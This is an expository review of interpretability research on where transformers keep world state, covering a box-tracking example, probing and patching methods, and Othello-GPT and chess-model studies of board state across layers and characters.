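# Where sequence models keep world state: layers, token positions and recomputation

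## World state, layers and token positions

To predict the next item in a sequence, a neural network often has to take account of a situation that the sequence does not state explicitly. For example, a list of chess moves does not show the board, and a program does not print the values of its variables after every line. Researchers use the term "world state" for the situation that the input so far describes or produces. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a network's behaviour from the numbers it computes internally, have recovered world states from many trained networks.

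It is less settled where a network keeps the state and how the state gets there. The network might keep one copy and update it as the input arrives, as a chess player moves pieces on a board. It might instead work the state out again at every step from the full list of moves, or compute it only when a prediction depends on it. How much it means to say that a network has "a model of the world" depends partly on which of these it does. The architecture also matters a good deal, and most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind current language models.

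### State updates

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, write the general form of the problem as s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t). The new state s_t depends on the old state s_{t-1} and the new input x_t, and f is the update rule. A small example with three boxes will serve throughout. It simplifies a task that Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave to language models, with seven boxes and operations that name the objects they affect:

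> The key is in Box A, the coin is in Box B, and Box C is empty. Move everything in Box B to Box C. Put the stamp in Box B. Move everything in Box C to Box A. Box A contains the

| After | Box A | Box B | Box C |
|---|---|---|---|
| the description (s_0) | key | coin | empty |
| "Move everything in Box B to Box C" (s_1) | key | empty | coin |
| "Put the stamp in Box B" (s_2) | key | stamp | coin |
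| "Move everything in Box C to Box A" (s_3) | key, coin | stamp | empty |

The correct continuation names the key and the coin. The order of operations matters because if the stamp had gone into Box B before the first move, it would also have ended up in Box A. The last operation does not mention the coin, so its effect depends on the state at that point.

A reader could also answer the question without applying f three times, by tracing backwards from the end. Box A received what Box C held, Box C had received what Box B held at the start, and Box B started with the coin. This method never produces a full list of the boxes' contents at any stage. In the notation of Mozer and colleagues, the chain of updates can sometimes be replaced by a single function g(s_0, x_1, ..., x_t) simple enough for a transformer layer to compute. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the network computed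 the intermediate states.

### The transformer as a grid

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes one vector for every token at every layer. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, write h_{t,l} for the vector at token position t after layer l (t now counts tokens, where in the box table it counted operations). With positions running left to right and layers bottom to top, the whole computation fills a grid. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) gives the rule for filling it in two lines, here without the normalisation steps:

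a_{t,l} = h_{t,l-1} + Attn_l(h_{1,l-1}, ..., h_{t,l-1})

h_{t,l} = a_{t,l} + MLP_l(a_{t,l})

Attn stands for attention, which brings in information from other positions, and MLP for a small network that works on one position at a time. Both add their output vector to a running sum at each position, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection, and the stream itself does no processing. What a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so different pieces of information can occupy different subspaces.

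Attention uses several heads in parallel. At position t, each head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from every position up to and including t. It converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one, then uses them to compute a weighted sum of the value vectors at those positions. Because the sum excludes later positions, the network cannot have used the question about Box A when it processes the word "coin" in the example.

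In these formulas, layer l at position t can read what layer l-1 computed at earlier positions, but not what layer l or any higher layer computed there. Suppose the network computes s_1 in layer 5, at the end of the first operation. A later position that builds s_2 from that copy can read it in layer 6 at the earliest, so s_2 appears in layer 6 or above, and s_3 higher still. With enough updates, a network that applies them one at a time in this way runs out of layers.

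Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, tested how much this hurts accuracy. They trained transformers to track an agent through 100 random steps and turns on a small grid. The standard design reached 68% accuracy, while a modified design, whose lowest layer can read the highest-level results from earlier positions, reached 100%. On short programs with three variables and conditional statements, the standard design reached 33.7% with four layers and 47.4% with eight, while the modified design reached 99.1%. These results show what small networks learned in training, but they don't prove what a transformer could compute. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer could in principle solve the grid task all at once from the list of actions. That is hard because the effect of each step depends on which way the agent is facing.

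### What later tokens can still read

A language model generates text one token at a time, and recomputing the whole grid of layers and positions for each new token would be wasteful. The keys and values at earlier positions do not depend on later tokens (*Lexico*, 2024), so the software saves them in the key-value cache. For each layer and position, the cache holds two linear projections of the hidden state, the key k = W_K h and the value v = W_V h (*InfoFlow KV*, 2026). *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) describes the cache as "write-once per token and read-forever" and puts its size for Llama-3-70B at 0.33 megabytes per token.

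Because cache entries cannot be changed once written, the entries at the word "coin" in the opening sentence still reflect a text in which the coin was in Box B, even after the first operation moves it to Box C. To keep its state up to date, a transformer has to write the new version at a new position, and its attention heads have to favour that version over the old one. No later position attends to the last layer's output, which affects later computation only through the token the model picks. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) accordingly treats the cache as the model's memory and the final-layer vector as a summary of the current step alone.

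Every transformer carries information forward in a loose sense. But the cache is closer to a transcript than to a state, since it grows with each token and keeps facts that have since become false. Fan and colleagues make a useful distinction between memory for past inputs, at which transformers excel, and a belief state, which tracks a situation that the inputs do not show directly.

### Probes, edits and patches

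Researchers usually train a probe to find out whether a vector h_{t,l} contains the state. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the standard account, in which researchers freeze the network, collect its activations on many inputs, and train a separate classifier to predict some property from them. For the boxes, the property might be the coin's location, with Box A, Box B, Box C and "nowhere" as the possible answers. Training a probe at each layer gives a layer profile, a curve of probe accuracy against depth. Training one at each layer and position gives a map of accuracy over the whole grid.

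A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the vector's components for each possible answer and picks the answer with the largest sum. A nonlinear probe has hidden layers of its own, so it can compute part of the answer itself. If the vector at the end of the third operation encoded only the operations so far, a large enough nonlinear probe could learn to carry them out and output a state that the network had never computed. Hewitt and Liang, whose work Belinkov reviews, measured a related problem by training probes on randomly assigned labels, which a probe can get right only by memorising. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one, and found that linear probes tend to have high selectivity and nonlinear probes low selectivity.

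Pimentel and colleagues, also discussed in Belinkov's review, argue instead for using the most powerful probe available to estimate how much information a vector holds. They are right about information, but the input text already determines the world state completely. Researchers mostly want to know whether the network has put that state into a form its later layers can use. A linear probe is a reasonable but rough stand-in for those layers because they read the residual stream through linear projections. It can miss a state stored in a form that is not linearly readable, so a failed linear probe does not prove that the state is absent.

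A successful probe of any type does not show whether the network uses the information the probe found, because the two are trained separately. Belinkov also reports that Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which a property was the same in every example, and so was useless for the task, and found that probes could still recover it.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a clear mismatch between what probes can decode and what the model uses in a 12-layer vision transformer that counts objects in simple images. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing the activations there left the answer unchanged. Replacing the middle-layer activations at the same patches flipped the answer, even though probes recovered the count only poorly from them. The study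 covers one network on toy images, checked on 20 image pairs, and Huang and Chang call their explanation preliminary, but it is enough to show that a model doesn't necessarily use information that a probe can decode. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a milder mismatch, after splitting a model's activations into many separate features. Removing the features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped the output far more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

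One remedy is to edit the activations. A linear probe for "the coin is in Box C" gives a direction w in activation space, and subtracting (w·h / w·w) w from h removes the component along it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) credits Elazar and colleagues with a test of this kind, which finds the direction, removes it, and measures how the model's performance changes. An experimenter can also push h towards "the coin is in Box A" and check whether the predictions change to match. The edit has to be selective, because almost any damage to h will change the output. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) therefore compares its edits with random ones and with edits aimed at the wrong target.

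Activation patching, described in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), needs no probe. The experimenter runs the network on a clean input and saves its activations, then runs it on a slightly different, corrupted input while overwriting chosen activations with the saved ones. For the boxes, the clean text could have a coin in Box B and the corrupted text a ring. The experimenter copies one h_{t,l} from the clean run into the corrupted run and checks whether the answer shifts from "ring" to "coin". Li and colleagues score the shift so that 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery of the clean answer.

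If copying clean activations into a corrupted run restores the answer, those activations were sufficient for it. If copying corrupted activations into a clean run breaks the answer, the activations they replaced were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither result implies the other. For example, if two positions each hold a usable copy of the coin's location, corrupting one may not change the answer, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the position played no part.

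### Carried, rebuilt and on-demand state

Papers on world models often conflate where the state is present with how the network computed it. At a given token position, the network could have updated an earlier copy of the state or recomputed it from the original inputs. A probe that finds the full board after every move shows that the state is present at those positions, but not which of these the network did.

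A network can handle world state in three ways. It stores carried state and updates the stored copy at each step, as in s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t). Rebuilt state is also present at every position, but the network computes it afresh at each one from the earlier inputs. On-demand state exists only at the position where a prediction needs it. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) gives a small example of rebuilt state in two-layer transformers trained on a number task. Two layers are too few to pass a running total from step to step, and experiments that swapped hidden states between runs confirmed that the networks recomputed the solution each time.

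Programmers distinguish eager evaluation, which computes a value as soon as its inputs are available, from lazy evaluation, which waits until something requires the value. *Recursive Program Synthesis from Sketches and Mixed-Quantifier Properties* (2026) uses both in one language. An "if" expression evaluates only the branch its condition selects, while every other function evaluates all its arguments before it starts. In these terms, carried and rebuilt state are both eager, and on-demand state is lazy. Mozer and colleagues draw a similar contrast between architectures. Transformers often postpone selecting the relevant information until they need it, whereas recurrent networks, which pass a fixed-size state from step to step, have to filter their input as it arrives.

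In the box example, the query token is the "A" in the last sentence, because it is the first token to show which box is in question. The network must name an object after "the", which comes two words later. Suppose a researcher trains linear probes for the contents of all three boxes at the end of each sentence and at that final "the". The following grid shows roughly what the results would be for an idealised network of each kind. The layer numbers are only illustrative.

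| | After s_0 | After s_1 | After s_2 | After s_3 | Final "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried | all boxes, from layer 1 | all boxes, from layer 2 | all boxes, from layer 3 | all boxes, from layer 4 | Box A, from layer 5 |
| Rebuilt | all boxes, from layer 3 | all boxes, from layer 3 | all boxes, from layer 3 | all boxes, from layer 3 | all boxes, from layer 3 |
| On-demand | not readable | not readable | not readable | not readable | Box A only, from layer 4 |

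The staircase in the top row follows from the one-layer-per-update restriction. Li and colleagues derive that, in general, a probe at layer l should get a fraction l/T of the states right over sequences of T steps. Real grids are harder to interpret because rebuilding can also produce a staircase if longer histories take more layers to combine.

Patching can help distinguish a network that carries its state forward from one that rebuilds it from the text. While the network processes the text with the coin, we replace every activation at the end of the second operation with those from the run with the ring. If the network carries its state through that position, its final answer should place the ring in Box A. If it rebuilds the state, later positions retrieve the coin from the opening sentence and the answer stays the same. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence than a changed one, since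 the network might hold a second copy of the state elsewhere.

Whether a probe can distinguish rebuilt state from on-demand state also depends on the task. In the box text, the model needs the contents of a box only for the last few words. In a game record, it has to predict the next move at every move, and which moves are legal can depend on any part of the board. A network that computed state only on demand would therefore compute most of the board at every move, and a probe would find the same thing in a network that rebuilt the board whether or not it was needed.

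## Board state by layer in Othello models

In Othello, one player places black discs and the other white discs on an 8×8 board. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and every trapped disc then changes colour. A filled square stays filled, but its disc can change colour many times, sometimes because of a move on the far side of the board. That makes the update rule harder to apply than in chess, where most moves change only two squares.

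In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves from the moves so far. It has eight layers, eight attention heads per layer and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which hold discs when the game starts. The main version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and nothing in the data described the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorised games can't explain this, because a model trained without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

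Comparing layers is more informative than comparing token positions, because most of the board should be readable at every position in a game record. The layers show the order in which the network computes the board state.

### Probe accuracy at each layer

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, while nonlinear probes got as few as 1.7% wrong. Li and colleagues concluded that the network stores the board in a nonlinear form.

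In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) traced the failure of the linear probes to the choice of labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and it represents each disc as belonging either to the player about to move or to the opponent. The representation of a black disc therefore changes after every move, and a linear probe for "black" cannot account for the change. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe trained on all move numbers together classifies up to 99.6% of squares correctly. In an earlier write-up, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda guesses that the nonlinear probes had read two simpler facts from the model, whose turn it was and whose disc was on the square, and computed the disc's colour from them.

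Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer network and found almost the same linear profile. They number their layers 1 to 8, while Nanda and colleagues label their columns 0 to 7 and define column 0 as the token embedding, before any layer has run. Taken literally, that definition would mean a probe could read 90.9% of the board from the embedding of the latest move alone.

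A linear probe on the embedding cannot have classified 90.9% of squares correctly into three groups, because it would then also tell empty squares from filled ones at least that often, and Nanda and colleagues report only 76.8% for that task. The linear figures match those of Hazineh and colleagues if column 0 means "after the first layer". The nonlinear figures in the same table follow the stated definition, with column 0 as the embedding, since their column 1 (88.6%) matches what Li and colleagues found after the first layer (88.7%). None of the papers mentions this shift, but it is hard to read the numbers any other way. The following table shows the percentage of squares each probe classified correctly.

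| After layer | Mine/yours/empty, linear (Nanda and colleagues) | Mine/yours/empty, linear (Hazineh and colleagues) | Black/white/empty, nonlinear (Nanda and colleagues) | Black/white/empty, nonlinear (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | – | – | 63.4 | – |
| 1 | 90.9 | 90.8 | 88.6 | 88.7 |
| 2 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 93.3 | 92.5 |
| 3 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 96.3 | 95.2 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 96.6 |
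| 5 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 98.3 | 97.6 |
| 6 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 98.7 | 98.2 |
| 7 | 99.6 | 99.5 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| 8 | 99.5 | 99.5 | – | 95.4 |

With the layers aligned, the gap between the two kinds of probe after the first layer is about two points. The original table appears to show a gap of 27 points at the start of the network (90.9% against 63.4%) because its layers are not aligned. Most of the improvement comes early under either labelling, and little changes after layer 5 or 6.

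Garg (2026) found a similar pattern in *How High Is 0.6?*, which probed the original Othello-GPT on 1,000 new random games and chose the best layer using held-out games. The best layer was 5 for black/white/empty and 6 for mine/yours/empty. The difference from the peak at layer 7 in the table means little, since the last three layers are within 0.2 points of each other. Garg also had far less training data for the probes, about 4,700 positions per square, and the nonlinear black/white/empty probe reached only 89.2%.

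### What 90% of a board amounts to

High probe accuracy can be easy to reach. About half the squares are empty in an average position, and Li and colleagues got about 74% of squares right with nonlinear probes on an untrained network, because random weights still preserve some information about the moves. Garg therefore tested a classifier on a summary of the moves that included who placed each disc and how long ago, but not which discs were later flipped, and it got about 80% of squares right.

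The linear black/white/empty probe scored 74%, below this baseline, so its score is no evidence that the network computes flips. The linear mine/yours/empty probe reached 98.6%, which closes more than 90% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. The 90.9% that Nanda and colleagues found after the first layer closes about half of that gap. The two papers used different test games, so the comparison is approximate, but a single layer seems to account for a good share of the flips.

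Average accuracy per square also doesn't show how often the whole board is right. If errors on the 64 squares were independent, 90.9% accuracy would give a fully correct board about 0.2% of the time (0.909^64), and 99.6% would give one about 77% of the time. The following table gives this estimate for every layer, alongside another measurement by Nanda and colleagues. They applied the network's final output step to the residual stream at each layer to see which move the network would have output if it had stopped there.

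| After layer | Wrong squares per board | Fully correct boards, if errors were independent | Top move illegal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 0.2% | 21.5% |
| 2 | 3.3 | 3% | 15.2% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 16% | 11.2% |
| 4 | 1.1 | 33% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 53% | 4.9% |
| 6 | 0.4 | 68% | 1.5% |
| 7 | 0.3 | 77% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 0.3 | 73% | 0.1% |

Errors on different squares are probably not independent. A network that misses a flip along a row of three discs gets three squares wrong, so the same average error affects fewer boards. If wrong squares always came in threes, the estimated share of fully correct boards would be about 13% after the first layer and 92% after the seventh. Errors are also more common late in the game, where Nanda and colleagues found that probe accuracy drops, so the average combines early boards that are nearly always right with late boards that often contain a mistake.

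Even so, the network's top move after one layer is already legal 78% of the time, though hardly any boards are fully correct at that layer by either estimate. Finding one legal move requires knowing much less than the complete board.

### From moves to colours

Empty squares are the easiest part of the board state to compute, because each token names a square and a played square never becomes empty again. The network only has to collect the tokens so far. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a short case study, finds that the embedding at each position records the square just played, and that some first-layer heads pass this information to other positions. Nanda and colleagues compared what the first-layer heads write for each move with the probe's direction for "empty". For the best-matching head, the two are nearly opposite, with an average cosine similarity of −0.862, where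 −1 is exactly opposite. A probe that separates only empty squares from filled ones scores 76.8% before the first attention step and 98.9% straight after it, before the first MLP.

The next piece of information is who placed each disc. The tokens do not name the player, but the players normally alternate, so a head can separate their moves by attending to every second position. Many heads do this. In the first layer, some heads attend only to the moves of the player about to move, while others attend only to the opponent's. Hazineh and colleagues report that these two kinds of head make up 63% of the heads in the first layer, 75% in the second and over 99% in the third and fourth, but only 22% in layer 7 and 27% in layer 8.

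Counting every second move as the same player's fails when a player has no legal move and must pass, because the input does not mark passes. Garg found that the network predicts a legal move 98.67% of the time after a pass, compared with 99.94% overall. The small drop suggests that the network usually detects the pass from the moves themselves.

The filled squares and who filled them roughly determine the board in Garg's baseline, which shows the position as if no disc ever changed colour. Flips are harder to compute because which discs a move flips depends on the colours before the move, and those depend on earlier flips. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the discs flipped by the latest move. Because most squares do not flip on any given move, they report F1 scores, which balance missed flips against false alarms. The score rises from 75 at the first layer they probed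 to 97 five layers later, with most of the gain in the first three of those five layers. The network also uses this information. When they removed the "flipped" direction for a disc that had just changed colour, the predictions moved towards the moves that would be legal if it had not flipped. Measured against those moves, the average number of mistakes fell from 1.686 to 0.486.

It is less clear how the network works out the flips, but *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* describes one small circuit in detail. When A4 is played and B4 and C4 are both filled, the circuit shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often correct, because a disc at A4 may well trap the discs next to it. But if B4, C4 and D4 all hold discs of the player about to move and E4 is empty, the opponent's new disc at A4 traps nothing in that row, and the circuit shifts all three squares the wrong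 way.

The case study suggests that the network builds the whole board by adding up many rules of this kind, each covering a few squares and right more often than not. The gradual rise in probe accuracy across layers fits that idea, because later layers would correct the errors of earlier ones. A fixed procedure that finished the board in one step would instead produce a jump in accuracy at some layer. Nanda and colleagues also found that the probes for different layers point in similar directions, which suggests that successive layers adjust the same estimate. But a single worked example cannot show that such rules account for most of the board, and whether a collection of them amounts to a model of the game is a separate question.

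### Rebuilt from the moves or read from earlier positions

Attention in layer 1 can read only the token embeddings, which encode the moves and their order. Anything a probe finds after layer 1 must therefore come directly from the moves, including which squares are empty and a board state that is already about 91% correct. So at every token position, the network rebuilds a rough version of the board from the moves since the start of the game.

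From layer 2 onwards, the model could also use results from earlier positions. As Nanda and colleagues note, it has too few layers to update a complete board once per move. An eight-layer network that worked this way would have the correct board after only the first eight of up to 59 input moves, or about 14% of positions, far below the estimates in the table. An associative scan, which merges neighbouring groups of updates in successive rounds, would need only about six rounds for 59 moves. But the combined effect of a group of Othello moves depends on the board before them, so it would be hard to store compactly.

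The network could also take an intermediate approach. Layer 5 at one position can read the output of layer 4 at the previous position, where about 98.3% of the squares are already correct. The network could start from that board, apply the latest move and correct whatever errors it can. Finished boards would be less useful. If the board at the previous move is complete only after layer 6, the current position cannot read it before layer 7, and by then its own board is also complete.

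Some of the attention patterns would suit a network that updates earlier drafts of the board. Hazineh and colleagues found that the heads that track one player's moves attend to the whole game in early layers, but only to the most recent moves in later ones. One head in layer 5 attends only to the last move or two. The probe for flipped discs is a further hint, because the flips are the difference between the previous board and the current one. None of this is conclusive, since attention weights show which positions a head reads but not what information it takes from them. A head that attends to recent positions might still be collecting the moves rather than a draft of the board.

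Evidence from Li and colleagues points more towards rebuilding the board from the moves. They grouped squares by how long each had been in its current state. Nonlinear probes of moderate size were most accurate on squares that had kept their state for a while, and less accurate on squares that had just changed or had not changed for a long time. If the network kept a good copy of the board and altered only the affected squares, accuracy would be unlikely to fall on squares that no move had touched. An old disc is harder to get right when the network rebuilds the board, because any later move might have flipped it.

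Li and colleagues also give an example in which they edited the activations after layer 5 at the latest token position so that the probe read the opposite colour at C4. One layer later, the probe read the original colour again. The network seems to have restored C4 from information outside the edit, which could have come from other token positions, where the moves were intact, or from traces that the edit missed in the same vector.

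A more direct test would be to patch one earlier position between two games whose boards differ in one square, as in the box example, and check whether the board at later positions changes. Li and colleagues edited only the latest position, so their edits cannot test this.

### Where the network uses the board

Edits to the activations suggest that the board does not matter most in the last layers, even though probes read it most easily there.

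Li and colleagues changed the colour of one disc in the network's activations and counted how many of the predicted moves were wrong for the altered board. The average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 when they edited every layer from the fourth to the last. On boards that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the network cannot have been recalling positions from training. Starting the edits in the first layers worked less well, and they attributed this to the board being represented unreliably there. Editing only the deepest layers failed because, although the probe then decoded the new board, the network had too few layers left to compute new moves from it.

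Nanda and colleagues repeated the test with a simpler edit. They added the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream, and averaged 0.10 errors when changing a disc's colour and 0.02 when erasing a disc. This is good evidence that the network uses the linear representation, since adding just one vector per square changes its predictions.

Both methods edit several layers in a row, so it is difficult to tell where the network reads the board. Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time. They took a point in a game with two possible next moves and ran the network on the game with the second move. At one layer, they replaced the activations with a vector that the probe decodes as the board after the first move. If the network relies on that layer's representation of the board, its predictions should shift toward those it would make after the first move.

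Averaged over 50 games, the edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no visible effect in the last two layers, although the probes are close to their highest accuracy there. Hazineh and colleagues infer that the board is complete by the middle of the network and that later layers read it from there. If so, the board can remain readable in the residual stream to the end without having any further effect. Li and colleagues report that the nonlinear probe's accuracy drops from 98.3% to 95.4% in the last layer, which might mean that the network has begun to overwrite the board.

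Nanda describes a neuron in layer 5 that shows how later layers could use the board. It seems to respond when C0 is empty, D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds one of the current player's own (rows start at 0). These squares lie on a diagonal, so a disc at C0 would trap the one at D1, and the neuron therefore detects one way C0 can be a legal move. Nanda says the model finishes representing the board at layer 4, one layer earlier. He appears to count from zero, which makes layer 5 the sixth layer.

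It is less certain how well a single edit works at that depth. Nanda reversed the colour of a disc with one edit after his layer 4, and the predictions changed to match. In the example from Li and colleagues, the network undid an edit made at the same place. Nanda's edit reverses the linear direction directly, while Li and colleagues adjust the activations until a nonlinear probe's output changes, which may leave much of the linear direction in place. But Nanda calls his editing result the weakest part of his investigation, because it rests on a few cases and needed some tuning. In later tests by Nanda and colleagues, the predictions changed only when enough layers were edited.

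Small models show even more clearly that probes can read a board state the model does not use. Hazineh and colleagues trained networks with one to eight layers. The smallest, with one layer and one head, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Probes on the first layer were about equally accurate in networks with one, four and eight layers. But replacing the encoded board had no useful effect on the predictions of the one-layer networks, while a network with four layers and a single head behaved much like the full-sized one.

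Hazineh and colleagues could edit one-layer networks only after their single layer, where only the linear step that produces the prediction remains. A move is legal only if several squares are in the right state together, and a linear step cannot check for such combinations. The edit was therefore likely to fail for the same reason as edits to the last layers of the large network. This test does not establish that one-layer networks compute a board and then ignore it, because the MLP inside the layer might have used a partial board before the edit, which the test would not detect. The result does show that a network can contain a largely correct board at a point where it is of no further use for the current prediction.

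### Moves that come before the board

If Othello-GPT always computed the board before the legal moves, the full board should be correct at an earlier layer than the moves. To test this, Nanda and colleagues compared two layers at every point in the game: the first at which their probes got all 64 squares right, and the first at which the network's top N predictions were exactly the N legal moves.

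In the first half of the game, the probes usually found a fully correct board at an earlier layer than the one where the network had all the legal moves right. From about move 30 onwards, the order was often reversed, increasingly so as the game went on. In a growing share of late positions, the probes found no fully correct board at any layer.

Requiring all 64 squares to be correct may seem too strict, since one wrong disc in a corner might not affect any legal move. Nanda and colleagues also tried two weaker criteria, requiring either 90% of the board or only the squares that make each legal move possible. The network still often identified the legal moves at an earlier layer than the required squares. This is probably because few squares are empty late in the game and most of them are legal moves, so the network can identify many legal moves by finding the empty squares and checking a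 few simple features around them. The empty squares are the only part of the board available after the first attention step.

The network still uses the board at this stage. When Nanda and colleagues repeated their edits after move 30, they got an average of only 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without an edit. Hazineh and colleagues found that their own edits worked less well late in the game and suggested that the network might then rely only on surface statistics. The results from Nanda and colleagues are evidence against relying on surface statistics alone. However, their edits changed several layers at once, so they could have influenced the final predictions even if the network had already found most of the legal moves in another way. Nanda and colleagues propose that the network has several circuits for legal moves, or that it makes a quick first prediction and refines it using the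 board in later layers.

They also leave open why the late boards contain more errors. These boards may be too hard for Othello-GPT to compute, so that it falls back on simpler methods, or it may never have learned to get the whole board right because it has simpler methods. In the second case, what the network computes would depend on what its predictions require, even in a game where it has to make a prediction after every move.

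## Board state by layer and by character in chess models

In Othello-GPT every token is a complete move, so the board has a definite state at every token position. Chess notation usually spreads a move over several characters. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers to predict this notation one character at a time, so researchers can test which characters, as well as which layers, the board can be read from.

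The training text was 16 million human games from Lichess, written in standard chess notation ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"). Each of the 32 possible characters is a token. One model has eight layers and the other sixteen, both with a 512-dimensional residual stream. Nothing in the text describes the board or the rules, but the models make legal moves 99.6% and 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 games, every one had left the training data by the tenth turn, so the models aren't just repeating memorized games.

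### Six layers of eight, twelve of sixteen

Karvonen trained one linear probe per square at each layer, with 13 possible classes: empty, or one of six piece types belonging to either player. Following the Othello work, he labelled pieces as "mine" or "yours", with separate probes for White's and Black's moves. He trained other probes to distinguish players with an Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength) below 1550 from players rated above 2050.

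| | 8-layer model | 16-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer by which the board is accurate | 6 | 12 |
| Squares correct, best probe | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Squares correct, untrained network | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| Wrong squares per board, best probe | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Layer where the skill probe peaks | last | last |
| Skill correct, best probe | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Skill correct, untrained network | 70.2% | 69.3% |

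The untrained networks score about 75% on the board partly because at least half the squares are always empty. The trained eight-layer model also does well on the pieces, with F1 scores from 0.973 for the opponent's rooks to 0.998 for the player's own king, compared with 0.48 to 0.68 in the untrained version.

The smaller model gets 99.1% of squares right after six layers, while the sixteen-layer model takes twelve to reach similar accuracy, even though the two have the same width and training data. Karvonen notes that one might instead expect an efficient network to work out the board as soon as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move.

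Training scores only the predicted character, so finishing the board at layer 12 works as well as finishing it at layer 6 if the last four layers can still pick a move. Using more layers may also help, since the deeper model makes about half as many errors per board. The layer at which a probe finds the board depends on how many layers the network has, so it is a poor guide to how much computation the board requires.

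Walker and Lyons (2026) estimated the necessary depth more directly in *Chess-World-Model* by training networks of one, two, four and six layers to output the exact position after every move. On human games, accuracy largely stopped improving at four layers. They also made the deeper networks wider and trained all of them directly on the board, so a model that learns only from game records may need more than four layers. On games of random legal moves, the architectures still differed in accuracy at six layers, which suggests that familiar positions account for some of the accuracy on human games.

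Probes for player skill reach their peak accuracy in later layers than probes for the board. Karvonen hypothesizes that the network computes the board and a range of possible moves while estimating the player's skill in parallel, and that the skill estimate affects which move it selects in the final layers. Each quantity would then be ready by the time the network uses it. But skill probes on untrained networks also improved with depth, which Karvonen calls peculiar, so part of the late peak may not come from anything the models learned.

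### Inside "12.Nf3"

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, a follow-up on the eight-layer design, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) read the board at the full stop after each move number, just before White's move. Linear probes find little board state at some other characters, and partway through a move, such as at the "f" in "Nf3", there is no clearly correct board to compare a probe with.

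The following table works through White's twelfth move, assuming that it puts a knight on f3.

| Character just read | True board | What the next character depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | complete, White to move | the move number |
| 2 | complete, White to move | the format |
| . | complete, White to move | which white pieces can move |
| N | undefined, a knight is about to move | squares the knights can reach |
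| f | undefined, only part of the move is known | which knight moves fit the "f" |
| 3 | complete, knight on f3 | whether the move gives check |
| space | complete, Black to move | which black pieces can move |

The true board is the same at all three characters of "12.", because no piece moves between them. A network that maintained the board at every token position would make it readable at all three. But the network can predict the characters after the two digits by counting moves, and it has to predict something about the pieces only at the full stop. If the board is hard to read at the digits and easy to read at the full stop, the timing fits a network that computes the board on demand. Karvonen and colleagues don't list the characters with little board state, so it is only a guess that the digits are among them. A linear probe could also miss a board that the network stores differently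 at the digits.

At the full stop, the network computes more of the board than the few squares involved in the next move, and the probes recover nearly all 64. Karvonen and colleagues could also read some consequences of the position at this character after the sixth layer. A linear probe for whether the player is in check has an F1 score of 1.00, and probes for the squares a player can legally move to average 0.92. Scores are lower for more demanding patterns, at 0.68 for forks, where one piece attacks two others at once, and 0.67 for pins, where a piece cannot move without exposing its king. The network may compute these patterns later, store them in a form that is not linear, or not compute them at all.

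### Pieces that have not moved

Near the start of a game, a probe can get most of the board right even if the model doesn't track the moves. The activations contain information about how far into the string each character is, and twenty characters in, the rook that started on a1 is almost certainly still there. A probe could therefore predict many of the pieces from the character's place in the string alone.

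To correct for this, Karvonen and colleagues leave out pieces that are still on their starting squares. They measured the size of the problem with a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features, only a few of them active at a time. After the first layer, where linear probes find very little board state, the autoencoder's features reconstructed the board with an F1 score of 0.52. When they excluded the unmoved pieces, the score fell to 0.01.

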